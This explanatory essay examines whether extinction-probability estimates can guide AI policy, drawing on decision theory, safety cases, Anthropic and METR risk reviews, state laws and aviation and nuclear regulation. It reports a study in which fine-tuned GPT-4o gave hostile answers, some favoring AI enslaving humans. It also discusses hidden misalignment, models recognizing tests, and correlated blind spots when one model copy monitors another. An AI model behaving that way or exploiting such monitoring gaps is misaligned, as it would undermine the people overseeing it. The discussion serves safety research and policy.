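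Knight reserves the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, and "uncertainty" for those they can't. Risk is fairly easy to manage. A champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat the loss as an expense, like labor. P(doom) is uncertainty in Knight's sense, since nobody has found a good class of past cases for it. Knight thought people still had to make judgments under uncertainty. He observed that manufacturers estimate their chances and also how far to trust their estimates, and he allowed that a judgment based on mere ignorance may have to do if nothing better is available.

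Many Bayesians reject Knight's distinction. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it, so a person who would bet at odds of 2 to 1 against something thinks it has a probability of 1/3. The economist Milton Friedman, quoted in Mises Wire, thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to "every conceivable event". On this view, a government has a p(doom) even if it declines to state one. If it agrees that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.1% of what a catastrophe would destroy, but still refuses to buy it, it is acting as if p(doom) were below 1%.

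*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that no probabilities can explain. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a second holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the color you bet on. Most people don't care which color they bet on, but for either color they would rather draw from the second urn. If they prefer the second urn for red, they must think red has less than a 50% chance in the first. By the same reasoning, they must think black does too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances have to add up to 100%.

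Ellsberg thought it reasonable to avoid bets at unknown odds, while his colleague Howard Raiffa thought people who did so needed more practice with the rules of decision theory. We can't infer a government's p(doom) from its refusal to buy a safety measure, because the government may just dislike unknown odds. But that dislike isn't a reason to let AI development continue, since building superintelligence is also a bet at unknown odds.

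### Using a range

A person who can't justify a single figure can use a range. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, argued that someone may see clearly that the evidence doesn't support an exact number, and that giving one would then be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares that person's beliefs to a committee in which every member has a precise opinion. Suppose the members' estimates of p(doom) run from 0.1% to 10%. They would all buy a measure that breaks even at 0.05% and all reject one that breaks even at 20%, but they would disagree about one that breaks even at 1%.

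Someone then needs a rule for settling the disagreement. The table gives the expected loss from three policies, including each policy's own cost. One unit is one ten-thousandth of what catastrophe would destroy. The modest policy costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk. The drastic policy costs 300 units and removes half of it.

| Policy | Loss if p is 0.1% | Loss if p is 1% | Loss if p is 10% |
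|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Modest measure | 10 | 91 | 901 |
| Drastic measure | 305 | 350 | 800 |

A very cautious government could choose the policy whose worst figure is lowest, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989. That policy is the drastic measure. A government that wants to do tolerably well whatever p turns out to be could instead compare each policy with the best one in the same column and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. That policy is the modest measure, which is never more than 101 units worse than the best, compared with 200 for doing nothing and 295 for the drastic measure.

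This is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't remove the disagreement about p(doom), because LeCun and Yudkowsky would also disagree about the range. If the range goes up to 50%, the modest measure can be 1,701 units worse than the drastic one, so the same rule leads to the drastic measure instead.

Evidence can never narrow a range of 0% to 100%, which represents total ignorance. No evidence can move the probabilities at 0% and 100%, and those in between continue to fill the range. Evidence can move a range of 0.1% to 10%. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of extinction would shift it to between about 0.3% and 25%.

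Ranges can also cause trouble when people make decisions one at a time. The philosopher Adam Elga uses two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, but someone with no idea of the bias might turn down both because neither seems clearly worth taking. Elga thought this counted against using ranges. Other philosophers found a decision rule that forbids refusing both bets, and he conceded the point, though their rule has odd implications in some other cases. A legislature could make the same mistake by rejecting a law that is beneficial only if AI is dangerous, and a month later rejecting a subsidy that is beneficial only if AI is safe.

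### What governments have to justify

A private person can act on a hunch, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public. They hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The ban would hurt many companies and researchers, and a government would have to tell them why a speculative risk justifies that harm. "Experts said 10%" is a poor answer if the experts can't explain how they arrived at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of nearer-term developments, such as AI's effects on jobs.

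They also point out that no realistic track record would reveal the errors that matter most here. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. On their assumptions, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better, even with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Yet the forecaster with the 1% floor would tell a government to buy every measure that breaks even at a probability of 0.1%.

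Policymakers also don't always understand the numbers as forecasters intend. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve "techno-optimist" for people whose p(doom) is about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

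Forecasters can reply that words are even worse than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean 1% to one reader and one in a billion to another. Numbers also make changes of opinion easier to see. Metaculus put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in December 2021, 45% on January 28, 2022, and 70% on February 11. In the weeks before Russia invaded on February 24, some well-known publications were reporting that it probably wouldn't. On this view, the exact spread of p(doom) figures matters less to policymakers than knowing which events would come before a catastrophe and how much risk they are willing to accept.

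A number is clearer than a word like "unlikely", but the Ukraine example is less helpful. That forecast could be checked within weeks, while nobody can check whether a rise in p(doom) reflects a rise in the danger. Forecasters also haven't answered the demand for reasons. An official who has to defend a ban still needs to explain why the number isn't a hundred times smaller.

Uncertainty about the risk is also a reason to doubt confident arguments for inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably *increase* existential risk, but they leave the argument for a later essay. One reader asks in the comments how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader accepts their advice to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thinks the policies should also do so if the risk is high.

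Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This is a fair rule for a ban whose harms are certain and whose benefits are speculative. But companies that build superintelligence may be endangering billions of people without asking them, and many of those people could reasonably reject the belief that superintelligence is safe. If a government owes an explanation to the developers it restricts, it also owes one to everyone else when it lets the developers go ahead.

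### How much an action changes the risk

Even a perfectly calibrated p(doom) wouldn't tell a government which laws to pass. P(doom) is the total risk, and the benefit of a law depends on how much the law would change it:

benefit = chance of catastrophe without the law − chance of catastrophe with it

The break-even calculation got around this by simply assuming that the measure removes a tenth of the risk.

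Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains the difficulty using asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be about 0%, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection program because of that. Astronomers avoid this problem by estimating the risk if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human action, and developers work to make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless for existential risk from AI.

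A government can compare the future it expects with a law to the one it expects without it, even if developers work on safety in both. Christiano guessed that the chance of takeover was 15% as things stood and would be 50% with no effort at prevention. This implies that all prevention together lowered the chance by 35 percentage points, but we can't tell from this how much of that reduction any one law would provide.

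A person with a low p(doom) can have more reason to support a law than a person with a high one. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 2% and thinks mandatory safety tests would halve it. A pessimist puts it at 95% and thinks the tests would lower it only to 94.9%, because a superintelligent system would pass them easily. The optimist expects the tests to reduce the risk by one percentage point, ten times the reduction the pessimist expects. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would make a catastrophe more likely, say by a tenth of its current probability, then people with a higher p(doom) should oppose the restrictions more strongly.

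## Safety work that does not start from an extinction probability

An optimist and a pessimist about AI may disagree about mandatory safety tests because they disagree about whether a dangerous system could pass them. Researchers can study that question by building tests and trying to fool them, without first estimating p(doom). The Cosmos Institute essay recommends such work because it produces claims that can be shown to be false.

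Betley, Tan and colleagues tested one such claim in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, some of them in favor of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave none. The researchers also trained another copy on the same flawed code, but with requests saying that the user needed it for a computer security class. That copy behaved almost normally, so the code alone couldn't be the cause.

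Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% and someone with a p(doom) of 90% can both accept this result and use it when deciding how to train the next model.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Developers turn test results into decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they must add safeguards. The rules on biological weapons in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are an example of how this is meant to work.

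In one trial, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to its system card for Claude 4 (2025), people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training acquire such weapons, which was its threshold for stronger safeguards. It therefore released the model in May 2025 with filters to block dangerous biological requests and with tighter security against theft.

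Getting from the trial to the filters didn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction, but someone had to decide how much help from a model is too much. That threshold depends on how many people want such a weapon and how many of them would fail without a model. Setting it therefore requires a judgment about likelihood, though a much narrower one than p(doom).

The safeguards can also fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings after finding a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months.

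A second threshold, for models that can automate AI research, has been much harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe this way was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, found that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and the answer options were crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

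Those tests soon became less useful. In June, METR ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but this conclusion also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's own best tests had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to show whether one was dangerously better than another.

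Anthropic still rated the risk as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed about the risk but said the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors.

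Critics also question what Anthropic would do if it clearly crossed a threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the third version of the policy abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance that the risk was low. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but a threshold is meant to settle what a company will do before it has a valuable new model to sell, and flexibility defeats much of that purpose.

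### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators began to require them from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments an AI developer could make. The simplest is that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it or that it can be trusted not to try.

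The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines these arguments in eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Another is that if such misalignment existed, people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

This argument doesn't start from p(doom), but it is full of probabilities. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The chance of misalignment that nothing would stop is then 5% × 40%, or 2%. Another reader who chooses 1% and 75% gets 0.25%, eight times less. (Neither is the chance of a catastrophe, since a misaligned model might still lack the ability or the opportunity to cause one.)

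Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence is three times as probable if the model is safe as it is if the model is misaligned. Four independent lines would lower the 10% to about 0.14%. If all four depend on the assumption that models can't recognize when they are being tested, they may together provide little more evidence than one line, which would lower the 10% only to about 3.6%. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations.

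Anthropic's risk ratings have risen as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the misalignment risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised the rating from "very low" to "low".

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that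 its methods would detect a higher risk.

So a company and its reviewers can agree that the risk is low for different reasons, and the reasons matter for the next model. An argument based on the model's lack of ability gets weaker with every improvement in AI, while one based on good safeguards could still hold. The review shows which argument someone is relying on, which a single p(doom) would not, but it doesn't measure how low the risk is.

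In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks most company claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. Developers report scores on alignment tests, for instance, but it's hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at those tests. She wants outside investigators to spend less time checking companies' arguments and more time forming hypotheses and gathering evidence to test them. She also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. The industry is still far from that standard, as the redactions in METR's November assessment show.

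### What three state laws require

None of the three main American state laws on advanced AI makes a developer's duties depend on a probability of extinction.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
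| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The laws' triggers are things officials can count or observe. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same revenue figure for New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies.

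SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law gives no percentage for "material", so developers have to judge how likely an incident must be to count. They must explain in their frameworks which capability thresholds they use. California therefore enforces the companies' own approach, with fines of up to $1 million, and its law has the same weaknesses as that approach.

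A court can determine what a company earned last year, but it has no way to determine whether a p(doom) is 5%. Revenue and computing power are still poor measures of danger. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations can still be dangerous, and so could a model from a small company.

### How aviation and nuclear power set numerical targets

Regulators in some other industries do set limits on the probability of disaster. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart says that any failure of an airliner's systems that would cause a fatal crash should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based the figure on accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible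 failures of this kind, so

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

Engineers can't test a new airliner for a billion hours, so they test its pumps, valves and sensors and look up how often similar parts have failed in service. They then combine these failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of failures would make the aircraft crash. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

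The calculation can go badly wrong if the failures share a cause. If one pump failure in a thousand comes from something that disables both pumps, both will fail together about once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often as calculated. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. Investigators could examine the wreckage, and engineers could correct their models. Airlines also fly tens of millions of hours each year, enough to show whether the overall accident rate is anywhere near the target.

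Nuclear engineers have fewer accidents to learn from and have had more trouble estimating risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used fault trees to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A 1978 review concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years. Five cores had melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is about one every 2,900 years. The study covered only American designs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how operating experience can reveal that an estimate was too optimistic.

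Under the Commission's 1986 safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of accidental death. About one American in 1,500 dies in an accident each year, so the limit is roughly 1 in 1.5 million a year. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, or 15,000 times the limit. Even LeCun's 0.01%, if spread over a century, would slightly exceed the limit.

A government could easily adopt the same limit for AI, but no developer could show that its system met the limit, because nobody knows how often alignment training fails, and there are no service records for superintelligence. Failures with a shared cause are also a bigger problem for AI than for pumps. Suppose a developer uses one AI system to watch another, and each misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both. If both are copies of the same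 model, they may miss the same actions, and then one in 100 gets through.

Aviation regulators don't try to estimate the probability of errors in ordinary software either. They require stricter development and testing for software whose failure could cause a crash. AI developers use capability thresholds in a similar way, except that aviation engineers can usually find out why a program failed.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

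Some researchers are trying to build for AI the kind of model that nuclear engineers use. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, developed nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack

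These numbers come from asking experts, and AI models playing the part of experts, what a given score on a hacking test would mean for each quantity. Many simulations then gave the range of possible results.

This chain of estimates resembles Carlsmith's, but other people have a good chance of correcting it. Companies and insurers record successful attacks and their costs, so a prediction that break-ins will double next year can be checked against those records. The weakest step is from a test score to a real attack, which still depends on expert judgment. Even a well-tested model of ransomware would be little help in judging whether an AI system would try to take control from humans.

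*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example a certain chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. The company would use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, then base day-to-day decisions mainly on those thresholds, because current risk estimates are too unreliable to follow directly. This seems to me the most honest arrangement available, because the company still has to guess how likely a given ability is to lead to harm, but it writes the guess down so that others can dispute it.

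### Preparing for AI that nobody can contain

Thresholds and safety cases apply to particular models, while resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense and argue that it needs much more attention. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, safety can't depend on aligning every model or on keeping dangerous ones away from everyone who might misuse them. They have founded a research organization, STABL, to work on resilience.

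*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts protective measures by whether they help people avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. To prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, a hospital could keep its old software off the internet, install tools that detect intruders, and practice treating patients with its computers down. All three would also help against attacks that don't use AI, so the hospital's managers don't need a p(doom) to justify them.

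The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that governments could do a lot of this without drastic new powers, though they have so far been reluctant to pay for it. It responds to a critic who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities make it unlike earlier technologies and justify restricting what companies may release.

Whether Kapoor and colleagues or Soares is right depends partly on how fast the danger arrives. Kapoor and colleagues think AI's effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change, which would leave time to adapt. If a system could go from harmless to unstoppable as suddenly as Soares expects, backup plans for hospitals wouldn't help much. Resilience work doesn't require a probability of extinction, but anyone who makes it central to AI safety is assuming that sudden disaster is fairly unlikely.

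Kapoor and colleagues are testing part of this view by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects, because many predictions of a sudden leap assume that AI will automate AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents wrote. The researchers will repeat the exercise with newer models, and the results could show that they were wrong.

### Safety researchers who avoid the number

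Some critics of p(doom) are very worried about extinction. Yudkowsky, who once gave a reporter a figure of 99.5%, has asked people to stop trading such numbers, which he says work in practice like "some sort of weird astrological sign". *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his reasons. He wants to know the risk *given* some course of action, and thinks people with the same number may have completely different expectations of what will happen. He also thinks that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully and that forcing a vague intuition into a percentage may distort it.

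Yudkowsky prefers to ask people what "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction. People reveal more about their views by answering "a worldwide ban enforced by treaty" or "better testing" than by answering 60% or 20%.

Commenters on the post also found his question hard to answer. One asked whose policy he meant, since the United Nations, American regulators and the heads of AI companies have very different powers. Another compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for 50 years. No policy could have guaranteed that, though some would have made an invasion less likely, and we need probabilities to say how much less.

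One commenter defended rough estimates of the chance of an AI takeover as a tool for deciding what to work on. This person constantly compares the risk in different situations, such as when the leading company is three years ahead of its rivals and when it isn't. Yudkowsky asked for this kind of estimate, of the risk given some course of action, so he and the commenter disagree less than they seem to. The post also quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who refused to give an interviewer a number. He wasn't confident in his answer, and he thinks asking for off-the-cuff figures implies they matter more than they do.

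King's objection in *Stop talking about p(doom)* is partly about persuasion. He points out that campaigners made the world take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously without asking the public to accept Bayesian probability. Most people find both AI extinction and putting a percentage on a one-time event odd, so hearing the two together makes both easy to dismiss. He recommends plain statements such as "It's risky" for general audiences and exact descriptions of the outcome for people comfortable with probability. A reader replied that "It's risky" invites the answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive, and that explaining why AI is different requires talking about probabilities.

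*In partial defence of p(doom)* treats the number as a way to start a conversation. The writer might ask an employee of an AI company for a p(doom) and use the answer to choose what to discuss next. If the employee says 80%, the two of them can skip the arguments for worrying and talk about what someone in that job should do. If the employee says less than 1%, the writer assumes the employee probably doesn't know those arguments. The writer's own figure is about 80%, but the writer admits to being "widely uncalibrated on such things".

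That is a reasonable use for a rough number, but a low answer doesn't always mean that someone is unfamiliar with the arguments. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project knew the arguments well and still put the probability far below 1% at the end.

### Choices that still depend on the size of the risk

The Cosmos Institute essay acknowledges that findings about deceptive models don't show how much to spend on AI safety rather than pandemic preparedness. It suggests that funders do what other institutions do when they can't calculate the odds: support several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and demand visible progress before spending more.

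Backing several approaches is good advice for the first few million dollars. It doesn't help much with the next few hundred million, because a funder still has to decide how much to give in total. Researchers also have to choose which claims to test. Many study whether models deceive their overseers because they think deception could lead to disaster. Someone who was sure it couldn't would probably study something else.

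Slowing down is the hardest decision to make without a view of the overall risk. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

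Unlike the six-week training delay, the condition on releases works like a threshold, because engineers can measure whether a filter has improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If so, almost all of its benefit has to come from what Anthropic's staff accomplish during the six weeks.

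Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% might see a six-week delay as a lot to give up for small improvements. Hubinger, who puts it above 10%, has reason to ask for a much longer one. With better tests, both could find out whether the security work had succeeded. To choose between a delay of six weeks and one of several years, they would also have to estimate how much danger remained and how much of it the extra time would remove.
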